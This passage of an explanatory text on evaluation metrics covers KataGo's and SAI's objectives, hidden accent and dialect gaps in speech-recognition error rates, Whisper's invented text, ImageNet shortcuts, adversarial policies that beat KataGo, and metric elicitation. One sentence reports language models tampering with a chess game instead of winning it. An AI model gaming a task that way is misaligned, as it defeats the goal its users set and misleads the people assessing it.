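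Another approach, called dynamic komi, keeps win probability as the objective but changes the komi that the program uses in its calculations. If the program is 15 points behind, it can add about 15 imaginary points to its own score. The game then looks even to the program, so it plays solid moves instead of desperate ones. If the opponent later makes a mistake, the program may have a real chance of winning again. A program that is ahead can subtract points, so that it has to keep playing well to win by the adjusted score. Kierulf reports that SmartGo uses dynamic komi when it is behind, and that the technique also produces more reasonable moves in handicap games.

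Dynamic komi suits programs that evaluate positions by playing fast games to the end, because each game produces a final score and komi is easy to change. Kierulf explains that it would not work well for AlphaGo because the value network estimates only who is likely to win, not by how many points, so changing komi wouldn't change its output. Silver and colleagues confirm that AlphaGo didn't use dynamic komi.

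Another research group had trained a network to give a separate win probability for each of 41 komi values, from −20 to +20. Morandin and colleagues object that it learned all 41 probabilities from the result of the same game, a method they consider unreliable, and that nobody had tested the network against players of professional strength.

### SAI's curve of win probability against komi

SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, estimates the win probability for every komi at once. Its network gives two numbers for each position:

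- α is the current player's expected lead on the board, before komi.
- β measures how settled the result is.

If k is the komi from the current player's point of view, positive for White and negative for Black, and x is a number of imaginary bonus points, the estimated win probability is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x))).

The expected final margin is α + k, and taking away that many points makes the win probability 50%. The curve is steep when β is large. This happens near the end of a game, when a single point can turn a certain loss into a certain win. The curve is much flatter early in the game.

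Suppose β is 1 and two moves lead to expected wins of 12 and 8 points. At the real komi, their win probabilities are 99.999% and 99.97%, which are hard to tell apart. If the program adds a hypothetical 10-point penalty, the probabilities become 88% and 12%, so the better move is obvious.

Learning this curve is harder than learning a single win probability, because each finished game shows only who won at one komi. SAI therefore branches some of its training games. It returns to an earlier position, changes komi to cancel the network's estimated lead, and plays on from there. If the estimate is right, each side should win about half of these games. Branching trains the network on unusual komi values in positions where they make sense. In their second paper, Morandin and colleagues report that they couldn't estimate the lead accurately without branching.

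When choosing a move, SAI can average the win probability over a range of penalties instead of using the real komi alone. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the range extends. The program finds the penalty that would reduce its current win probability, p(0), to

0.5λ + (1 − λ)p(0).

If the current win probability is 90% and λ is 0.5, the range runs from no penalty to the penalty that would lower the probability to 70%. If λ is 1, the range extends to the penalty that would make the game even. SAI plays only to win when λ is 0. If SAI is behind, the same formula gives it bonus points instead of penalties.

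The range stays fixed while the program searches ahead. If it changed during the search, the program would give itself bonus points in positions where a blunder had put it behind, and would underestimate the damage.

Another setting, μ, excludes the smallest penalties. When μ and λ are both 1, the program always evaluates the game as if it were even and plays for every possible point.

Moves A and B show the risk in averaging. If the range runs from 0 to half a point, A's average is 99% and B's is 60%. If it runs from 0 to 10 points, B's average stays at 60%, but A's falls to about 5% because A never wins by more than half a point. SAI would then choose B, the riskier move. A wide range is safest when the program can lose some of its advantage and still win.

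### What SAI gained and lost

Morandin and colleagues tested these settings on the 9×9 board. Each of three strong networks played 400 games per setting against itself and against a much weaker network that was still better than a strong amateur. The table shows averages for the strong networks when they played White. The margins are averaged over only the games they won.

| Setting | Against itself: wins | Against itself: margin | Against weaker network: wins | Against weaker network: margin |
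|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play only to win (λ = 0) | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 61.8% | 11.4 | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 57.3% | 13.6 | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 43.8% | 15.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0, only when win probability is above 50% | 60.8% | 18.8 | 95.5% | 23.5 |

Against the weaker network, setting λ to 1 more than doubled the average margin and hardly reduced the win rate. Against an equal opponent, the same setting lowered the win rate by about 12 percentage points. The program did much worse when it always treated the game as even, because it then lost many games to the weaker opponent as well.

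Restricting the penalties to positions where SAI was ahead increased the margins further while keeping most of the wins. A teacher or analyst might accept the lost wins, but someone entering a tournament would not. These results are averages, and the three networks differed greatly, especially when they played themselves.

SAI also did better than Leela Zero in the amateurs' blind review. The reviewers looked at 20 games that SAI, with λ set to 1 and μ to 0, won against the same weaker network. They found needlessly weak moves in two of them, compared with nine of Leela Zero's 20. SAI's average margin was 16.0 points, against 6.3 for Leela Zero. But SAI had lost six of the 200 games its sample came from, while Leela Zero had lost none. The comparison also involved two different programs, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new objective. The table is better evidence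 of that because it compares the same networks under different settings.

SAI could also handle handicaps. In a match against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, it gave up two more points after each win. SAI won the first three games as White, with penalties of 0, 2 and 4 points. It lost the fourth with a penalty of 6, then won the fifth by 1.5 points with the same penalty, playing Black. Since the program played only to win in this match, its success came from learning with many values of komi rather than from seeking larger margins.

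Imaginary bonus points helped less reliably when SAI was far behind. In one test, the weaker network started with two handicap stones and White had a komi of 6.5. Setting λ to 0.5 raised the win rates of two of the three strong networks from below 5% to 12.0% and 22.5%, but made no noticeable difference to the third. Results were inconsistent in games with less extreme handicaps. Raising λ to 1 never improved on 0.5.

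### KataGo's utility for wins and points

To suit game analysis and handicap play, KataGo adds a limited reward for points to the reward for winning. If x is the final margin, the utility that *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* gives for a 19×19 board is

U(x) = sign(x) + 0.5 × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / 19).

The sign is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term rewards a better score, but the arctangent flattens out, which keeps the term between −0.5 and +0.5. Every win is therefore worth more than 0.5 and every loss less than −0.5, whatever the margin.

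The number x₀ sets the centre of the curve, where an extra point is worth most. With x₀ at zero, the expected utilities of moves A and B are:

- A: 0.99 × 1.008 − 0.01 × 1.008 ≈ 0.99
- B: 0.60 × 1.258 − 0.40 × 1.082 ≈ 0.32

KataGo would therefore choose A, whereas a program that maximises the expected margin would choose B. Without the score term, A would be worth 0.98 and B 0.20. The score term raises B's value because of the chance of a 20-point win, but by far too little to make up for B's extra losses.

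At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the final margin it predicts. This keeps points valuable even when one side is far ahead. Suppose KataGo predicts a 30-point win and finds a move that would make it 32. The two extra points add 0.033 to the utility with x₀ at 30, but would add only 0.009 with x₀ at zero, because the curve would be nearly flat at a 30-point margin. The same adjustment rewards the program for reducing the margin of a loss when it is far behind.

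The formula also shows how much win probability KataGo would give up for points. Each percentage point of win probability adds 0.02 to the utility, so those two extra points are worth about 1.7 percentage points. If a move that gains two points lowers the win probability by less than that compared with a safer move, KataGo chooses it. This is a simplification, because KataGo can't predict the final margin exactly. It predicts an average and a spread, and calculates the expected utility over the likely margins.

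The trade may help a student who is reviewing a game, but it could occasionally lead to a lost match. During KataGo's main training run, its developer lowered the weight on the score from 0.5 to 0.4 after two days, which reduces the value of the two points to about 1.3 percentage points.

KataGo also trains with varied komi, and in 5% of its training games Black may receive extra free moves. It finishes its training games instead of resigning so that it can learn from the final score.

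Predicting the score helps KataGo learn, apart from the score's role in its utility. The network has to predict the final margin and the owner of each intersection, as well as the winner. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the final ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't. In shorter test runs, a version without the margin and ownership predictions needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. A developer who only wants a program to win may therefore still benefit from having it predict the margin.

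KataGo beat a strong earlier program, ELF OpenGo, in 239 of 400 games when both searched the same number of positions per move, so rewarding points evidently didn't prevent it from playing very well. But KataGo differed from ELF in many other ways, and the KataGo paper includes no test that removes only the score reward, so the effect of that reward on its win rate is unknown.

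## Averages over speakers, pictures and opponents

KataGo's 60% win rate against ELF OpenGo is an average over games with one opponent, and it doesn't predict how KataGo would do against a very different one. Word error rate and accuracy are also averages, over the recordings or pictures the evaluator chose. A system with a good average can still fail with particular speakers, scenes or opponents, especially ones that are rare in the test or missing from it.

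### How an average can improve while one group loses

Suppose a test set has 10,000 words. Speakers with accent A say 9,000 of them and speakers with accent B say 1,000. A developer replaces an old recogniser with a new one:

| | WER, accent A | WER, accent B | Total errors | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 20% | 900 + 200 = 1,100 | 11.0% |
| New | 7% | 30% | 630 + 300 = 930 | 9.3% |

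The overall WER improves, although the WER for speakers with accent B rises from 20% to 30%, while for other speakers it falls from 10% to 7%. The overall WER weights each group by its share of the words, so the result depends on the mix of speakers in the test. If s is accent B's share, the new recogniser changes the overall WER by 10s − 3(1 − s), or 13s − 3, percentage points. The overall WER therefore rises whenever s is above 3/13, about 23%. A call centre where a third of the words come from callers with accent B would have a WER of 13.3% with the old recogniser and 14.7% with the new one.

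*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. Moving from Whisper's medium model to its large-v3 model lowered the overall WER from 12.59% to 10.96%, but raised it from 13.2% to 19.0% for speakers with an Indian accent. The larger model substituted fewer words for these speakers, but it added many more, with insertions rising from 1.5 to 9.6 per 100 words in the reference. For a sentence about an officer named Boyd, it wrote "the 1st day of" repeatedly. Only 511 of about 16,400 recordings were of speakers with an Indian accent, so their higher error rate hardly affected the overall WER.

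### Human-level transcription of telephone calls

In 2016, Microsoft's researchers announced that their recogniser had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used two standard sets of test calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss a set topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The next year IBM's researchers, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, measured human performance again and got lower error rates:

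| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 percentage points there is about 21 words. The human error rate also depends on how carefully people transcribe. Microsoft added the test calls to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm, where one person typed each call and another corrected it. IBM had three people transcribe everything separately, listening three or four times, before a senior colleague checked their work. Both ordinary professional work and this more careful work are reasonable definitions of human performance, but only the first supports the claim of parity.

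The choice of calls also mattered. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, so a recogniser could learn their voices. They trained their own system on nearly 2,000 hours of Switchboard-type calls but only 15 hours from CallHome. On CallHome, it made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber.

The two tests together contain under four hours of speech. Averages this close to human performance on telephone calls are very weak evidence of how well a system transcribes a doctor's dictation, speech on a noisy street or an accent that the calls don't include.

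### Gaps between groups of speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product had the lowest rates, 27% and 15%. The interviews differ from the telephone calls in the 2016 test, and the product may differ from the research system, so the figures show how narrow the parity claim was without refuting it.

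Even the group averages understate the difference. If a transcript with a WER above 50% counts as unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' clips produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, argue for this reason that an average isn't enough. They would almost always prefer the recogniser whose results vary less if two had the same WER.

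The Black speakers lived in three places in the eastern United States and the white speakers in two parts of California, so differences in region or recording could have contributed to the gap. But the results from Rochester, New York, suggest that dialect explains much of it. Speakers there used fewer features of African American English than the other Black speakers, and their clips had a median WER of 20%, close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites, even though all the Black speakers' interviews came from the same collection. When Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had worded identically, the gap was just as large, which suggests that the cause is pronunciation more than vocabulary or grammar.

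Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances and compared the effects of two features of the dialect. One is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and the other is shortening a final cluster of consonants, as in "tes'" for "test". The missing verb had the larger effect on the WER of the whole utterance. The shortened consonants mostly caused errors in the word that contained them, which barely changed the WER. A recogniser can therefore keep getting the same kind of word wrong with little effect on its average WER. Larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser had lower WERs overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

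A test that compares only two groups can also miss a gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports results for four systems on speech from the Pacific Northwest. IBM's system had a WER of 21% for both African American and white speakers but 35% for ChicanX speakers, so a comparison of only the first two groups would have found no gap.

#### Newer recognisers

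Ginjala and colleagues also tested nine recent recognisers on Fair-Speech, a set of recordings of Americans from different backgrounds reading the same prompted sentences. Black speakers had the highest WER with all nine. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER for Black speakers, 8.5%, but that was three times its 2.8% for white speakers. The older Wav2Vec2 had the smallest ratio between its worst and best groups, 1.58, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%. Choosing by the ratio alone would mean picking a recogniser that is far worse for every group.

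*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that in Fair-Speech, people aged 31 to 45 have a higher WER than every other age group. This has no obvious cause, so it probably reflects which speakers happened to be in each group. The same problem could distort the racial gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because other datasets show a similar gap.

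Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked in *Connecting the Dots* whether such gaps are closing. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points across the datasets, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of them. In one of those two, it widened again with the latest releases.

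These figures describe the worst-served accent in each dataset, so a typical accent would show a smaller gap. Sixteen systems are also too few to detect a slow improvement reliably. The largest setback, a rise of 65 points for one accent, came with a model that Meta had built to cover more languages, not to improve English. Still, a buyer can't assume that a newer recogniser is better for every accent.

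A fair result in a quiet room may not carry over to a noisy one. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the most even results across accents on clean recordings, but when Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise, its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents.

#### When the best recogniser depends on the speaker

The ranking of products sometimes differs between groups of people, but a gap between groups needn't change which product is best, since every product may be worse for the same people. In *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested six services on people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Every service had a WER 6 to 10 points higher for them than for a control group.

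The average WER varied with the type of aphasia. It was 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for those who struggle to get words out, compared with 7% for the control group. Whisper ranked third of the six for the mildest type and last for the most severe. The last-place result is uncertain because it rests on only 97 recordings, but a clinic for severe aphasia would be unwise to choose by the overall ranking.

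### Text that nobody said

Some errors are serious but too rare to change an average much. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper, each more than once, in April and May 2023. They looked for transcripts that changed between runs and had more words than the human reference, then checked those by hand. Whisper had invented whole phrases or sentences in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true share was probably higher, because this method misses inventions that are the same in every run.

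One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper continued with a recipe that called for a large mixing bowl. The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful because they added violence, made-up people or illnesses, or phrases typical of a broadcaster or a website. A reader of a patient's record or a court transcript would have no way to tell an invented sentence from a real one.

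WER counts these words but gives them the same weight as ordinary slips. Suppose recordings average 14 words and a recogniser adds 20 invented words to one recording in every hundred. Those 20 errors in 1,400 words raise the WER by 1.4 points. The WER would rise by the same amount if the recogniser instead got one more "a" or "the" wrong in every 70 words.

Whisper also invented text more often for people with aphasia, in 1.7% of their recordings compared with 1.2% of other speakers' recordings. People with aphasia pause more, and recordings with longer stretches without speech had more invented text. When the researchers reran the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still contained invented text. But Whisper also added new invented text to one of 250 randomly chosen recordings.

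#### Which recognisers do it, and how often

At first, only Whisper seemed to have this fault. Five competing services produced no invented text on the same 187 recordings, but the comparison favoured them because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. Mei and colleagues searched the output of all six services on a larger set and again found invented text only in Whisper's. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 were in transcripts of people with aphasia.

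Later work found invented text in other recognisers too. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people listen to 3,611 clips from earnings calls and mark any transcribed text that matched nothing in the audio. All seven recognisers they tested, including three NVIDIA models unrelated to Whisper, had invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates are far above what a user would see, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. They also counted small additions such as "okay" and "thank you", which earlier searches for whole invented phrases would have missed. Even so, a language model rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe. Some occurred in transcripts with a WER of only about 6%, so a low WER doesn't rule them out.

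Newer models do much better on ordinary test recordings. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that several current recognisers invented text in at most about one in 7,000 English recordings. For one of them, the rate rose to 1.8% on speech that switches between languages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found low rates for two speech models on European Parliament speeches and rates of up to 20% on CallHome's noisier calls. The studies define invention differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. But within each study, the rate varies too much between types of recording for one average to represent them all.

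Silence is the extreme case, because recordings without speech have no WER of their own and most test sets leave them out. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Evaluators can measure this fault directly by counting how often any text appears. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which may spread the fault.

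### Repeating ImageNet's collection

Accuracy depends on the choice of pictures in the same way. When Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection process to gather new pictures, models were less accurate on them but mostly kept their ranking. A model that led another by one point on the old pictures led it by about 1.1 points on the new ones.

The researchers had made three test sets from their new pictures. They differed in how readily online workers had agreed that a picture showed its class:

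| New test set | Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Pictures that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The same models could therefore score 12 points lower than before or 2 points higher, depending on a choice that most readers of an accuracy figure never hear about.

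Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that even the matched set was harder than its makers intended. Only a few workers judged each picture, so the share who selected it depended partly on luck. A picture selected by 7 of 10 workers might be one that only 60% of all workers would select. If the pool of new pictures contains many of these harder pictures, matching by the observed share lets too many of them in. After correcting for this, the researchers could explain all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

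Newer models still score lower on the matched set from the repeated collection than on the original pictures. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest model reaches about 88% on the original pictures and 81% on the matched set. If the matched set is harder, much of the remaining difference is due more to the pictures than to the model.

### Backgrounds and textures

New test data collected by the same procedure as the old may not reveal a model's weaknesses. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, a classifier can score well by recognising grass, and testing it on more photographs of cows in fields won't expose the problem. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut.

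In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested whether classifiers use backgrounds as a shortcut by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Classifiers could often identify the right class from the background alone. With the most misleading background for each object, they got up to about 88% of the pictures wrong. More accurate models tended to rely on backgrounds less, so in this respect higher accuracy went along with what designers want.

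Texture is another shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, the figure was 22%. Ordinary test pictures don't show whether a classifier relies on shape or texture, because real cats have both the shape and the fur of a cat.

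Models that combine pictures with language have moved closer to the human reliance on shape but haven't matched it. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) shifted the share of shape answers between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the question. None of the models they tested came near the human figure. An object's surroundings also still affect the results. EVA-02 lost its lead over SigLIP2-g when Volkov and colleagues cropped the pictures.

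Grass is evidence that a blurry brown animal is a cow, and relying on that shortcut may do no harm when sorting holiday photographs. The shortcut becomes a fault when the classifier has to work where the usual clue is missing or misleading, for example when a cow is standing on a road.

### Winning by a scoring rule

A win rate is an average over opponents, and its weak spots are harder to find because strange opponents rarely turn up by chance. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to produce such opponents in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained new programs, called adversaries, against fixed versions of KataGo rather than against copies of themselves. An adversary could get the KataGo network's output for any position but couldn't see its parameters. It began by playing early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

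Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, a version about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played terrible Go. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as players do when nothing is left to gain. The adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points.

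The adversary won because of the scoring rule, and human players would have given KataGo the win. They normally agree on which stones cannot survive and remove them before counting, but the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go treat every stone still on the board as alive. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour, so the adversary's stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory.

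KataGo had trained and played under these rules, so it did fail at its own objective. But the failure is weak evidence about its skill at the game people play, and it was easy to prevent. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one, so it lost little strength.

A win rate counts a program's wins regardless of how it won them. In 2025, researchers told language models to beat a strong chess engine, and some models sometimes tampered with the game instead of winning it on the board.

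### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the protected KataGo. This adversary doesn't depend on scoring to win. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo reacts too late to save it.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attack won more than 97% of games against the ordinary version at superhuman settings. Examining more positions reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of games at 10 million positions per move.

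The adversary used less than 14% as much computation for training as KataGo, and even amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player a single number, and the player with the higher number should usually win. The adversary's rating would have to be higher than KataGo's, and KataGo's higher than an amateur's, so the adversary's couldn't also be lower than the amateur's.

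### Why strength in self-play need not carry over

If q(o) is the share of games against opponent o, and w(o) is the program's win rate against that opponent, then its overall win rate is

W = Σ q(o) w(o), added up over all opponents o.

In self-play, every opponent is a copy of the program or an earlier version of it. Training improves the program's win probability against those opponents but gives no direct evidence about how it will do against others. A normal tournament does little to reveal a weakness that few opponents exploit. If a program wins 99.9% of its games against each of 999 ordinary opponents and 3% against one that knows its weakness, its average across all 1,000 opponents is still 99.8%.

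Self-play removes a weakness only if the copies playing each other find it. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, because any weakness gives one side a way to win and training then removes it. Actual training visits only a tiny part of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. KataGo's copies play well, so they are unlikely to reach the odd-looking positions that the adversary creates. Its network has probably seen few such positions and judges them badly.

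Search can correct some of these errors by looking further ahead, which is why the adversary won less often when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. But the search relies on the same network, so if the network does not detect the danger to the ring, the search may spend little computation on the moves that would save it.

Other researchers had argued that circular results should become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. That may still be true when all the opponents are trying to play well, but it doesn't hold for an opponent trained only to beat one program.

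The weakness hardly matters to someone who studies ordinary games with KataGo, because the positions that expose it seldom arise, but it matters a great deal to anyone who runs the program where an opponent can practise against it and profit from a win.

### Attempts at defence

Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo shown the attack during training still had the underlying weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. The first trained KataGo on hand-built positions resembling the attack. The second alternated for several rounds between training a new adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

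Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on capturing a ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to avoid particular versions of the trap, but not to judge rings correctly in general. Their win rate against the old adversary had improved, but that rate was also an average over games against a chosen opponent.

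## Choosing a metric and checking it in use

KataGo's win rate hid a serious weakness until researchers went looking for one. Anyone who has to choose a metric can look for its weaknesses before relying on it. The work has six steps:

1. Name the decision that the number will inform.
2. List the possible mistakes, what each one costs and who bears the cost.
3. Build pairs of outputs on which the metric and those people are likely to disagree.
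4. Measure how often the metric and the people rank real systems in the same order.
5. Add a second metric, or a limit, for whatever the metric misses.
6. Repeat the checks after anyone has optimised the system.

### The decision and the people it affects

The same transcript can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Von Neumann and colleagues point out that a wrong speaker label does little harm in live captions, because viewers can usually see or hear who is talking. A transcript used for a summary has to preserve the meaning, but missing filler words hardly matter.

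The decision also affects how hard the metric must be to game. Von Neumann and colleagues ask that a metric for ranking systems from different teams be "unfoolable", meaning it has no obvious way to improve the score without improving the system. A developer looking for faults in their own recogniser can use a cruder measure, such as a count of speaker mix-ups, because they have no reason to game it.

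Different mistakes often affect different people. When a hospital buys a recogniser for dictated notes, small errors waste typists' time and large ones may harm patients. The manager who signs the contract may suffer from neither, so the manager's own impression of the transcripts is a poor guide to how serious the errors are.

### An example with two recognisers

Suppose the hospital tests two recognisers on 10,000 dictated words. Doctors mark an error as critical if it could mislead someone about a patient's condition or treatment, as a dropped "no" could. Each minor error adds 1 point to a recogniser's penalty, and each critical error adds 50.

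| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 500 | 700 |
| WER | 5% | 7% |
| Critical errors | 12 | 3 |
| Total cost | 488 + 12 × 50 = 1,088 | 697 + 3 × 50 = 847 |

A has the lower WER but makes more critical errors. If a critical error counts as c ordinary errors, the two systems' totals are equal when 488 + 12c = 697 + 3c, so c is about 23. As with the pneumonia scans, the hospital only has to decide whether a critical error is more or less than about 23 times as bad as an ordinary one.

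The answer depends on what happens to the notes afterwards. Suppose a proofreader catches nine in ten critical errors, and fixing one carries a penalty of 1, like any other correction. The average penalty for a critical error is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. That is well below 23, so A becomes the better choice, with a total penalty of about 559 against 715.

The small number of critical errors is the weakest part of this comparison. With a weight of 50 for each critical error, B would lose its advantage if its long-run average were 8 critical errors per 10,000 words instead of 3. A recogniser with that average would make 3 or fewer in about 4% of tests this size, if its critical errors are independent. A's count is uncertain too, so the hospital should test more recordings before it signs a long contract.

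### Learning costs from people's choices

Doctors may find it easier to choose between two sets of results than to say whether a dropped "no" is 20 or 40 times as bad as a misspelling. A doctor who prefers B to A treats a critical error as more than 23 times as bad as a minor one. The hospital could then offer a choice between B and an imaginary recogniser that makes 500 errors, 8 of them critical. Those two are equally bad when c is 41. A doctor who prefers B to A, but the imaginary recogniser to B, puts the ratio between 23 and 41.

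Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, turned this idea into a general method, called metric elicitation. They had found little formal guidance on choosing a metric beyond a few common defaults. For a classifier that answers yes or no, the costs of the two mistakes determine the probability at which it should raise an alarm. Finding a person's costs therefore amounts to finding the threshold whose results that person likes best:

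1. Take five evenly spaced thresholds, at first 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and work out how many correct answers, missed cases and false alarms each would produce.
2. Ask the person to choose between the results of each neighbouring pair.
3. Keep the half of the range that contains the preferred threshold.
4. Repeat with five thresholds from that half, until the range is narrow enough.

Each round halves the range, so a few questions give a fairly precise result. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the method still works when some answers are unreliable.

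*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of metric elicitation with real users. Ten people chose between imaginary systems for diagnosing breast cancer, based on a model trained on half of a set of 699 cases. For each pair, a screen showed how many of 100 patients each system would diagnose correctly and incorrectly. The search stopped after five rounds, when the range was narrower than 5 percentage points. The participants then made 15 more choices without knowing the search was over. For nine of the ten, the metric inferred from their earlier answers predicted more than 85% of these choices.

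All ten participants knew that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Their choices implied that it was from about 2 to about 31 times as bad. High ratios are imprecise, because a small change in a low threshold changes the ratio a lot. For the two participants at 31, the final range is consistent with any ratio from about 20 to 63.

Ali and colleagues didn't compare the method with a simpler one, such as asking for a rough guess, so its advantage is unknown. The participants were aged 25 to 28 and none reported expert knowledge of healthcare, so a clinic shouldn't adopt their ratios. Their ratios also varied widely. If the hospital's doctors differed as much about dictation errors, some would choose A and others B, and even with better questions, the hospital would have to decide whose judgement counts.

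*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the method to classifiers with many classes and to trade-offs between overall performance and fairness to different groups.

### Comparing the metric with people's judgements

A list of mistakes is never complete, so the next step is to look for pairs of outputs that the metric ranks wrongly. The two transcripts of the asthma sentence are one example. An evaluator could build others by changing a dose from "fifteen" to "fifty" or adding a fluent sentence that nobody said. For a photo app, a pair might compare one insulting label with two confusions between dog breeds. Aksënova and colleagues suggest using synthetic speech to test kinds of words that are rare in ordinary recordings.

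These pairs show what the metric can miss, but they exaggerate how often it goes wrong, because the evaluator chose them to show its failures. To find out how often the metric misranks real systems, the evaluator also needs people to judge ordinary outputs without knowing which system produced them. Five recognisers, for example, form ten pairs. A metric that ranks nine of those pairs the same way people do looks good, but it still selects the wrong recogniser if the tenth pair is the top two.

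Ranking systems reliably takes many human judgements. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which tests metrics for computer-written text, nine people made several dozen comparisons for each text generator. The paper uses the results only to sort the generators into broad tiers. If people prefer one system in 30 of 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so its 60% share could easily be due to chance.

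Language models can make many more comparisons than people, but they need checking too. In the same paper, one model's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with people's, while another's had almost none. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) predicts that a language model will be more consistent than a group of people, because a single model makes every judgement. A consistent model can still prefer the wrong things, so the paper also measures how far its preferences are from people's.

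### A second metric or a limit

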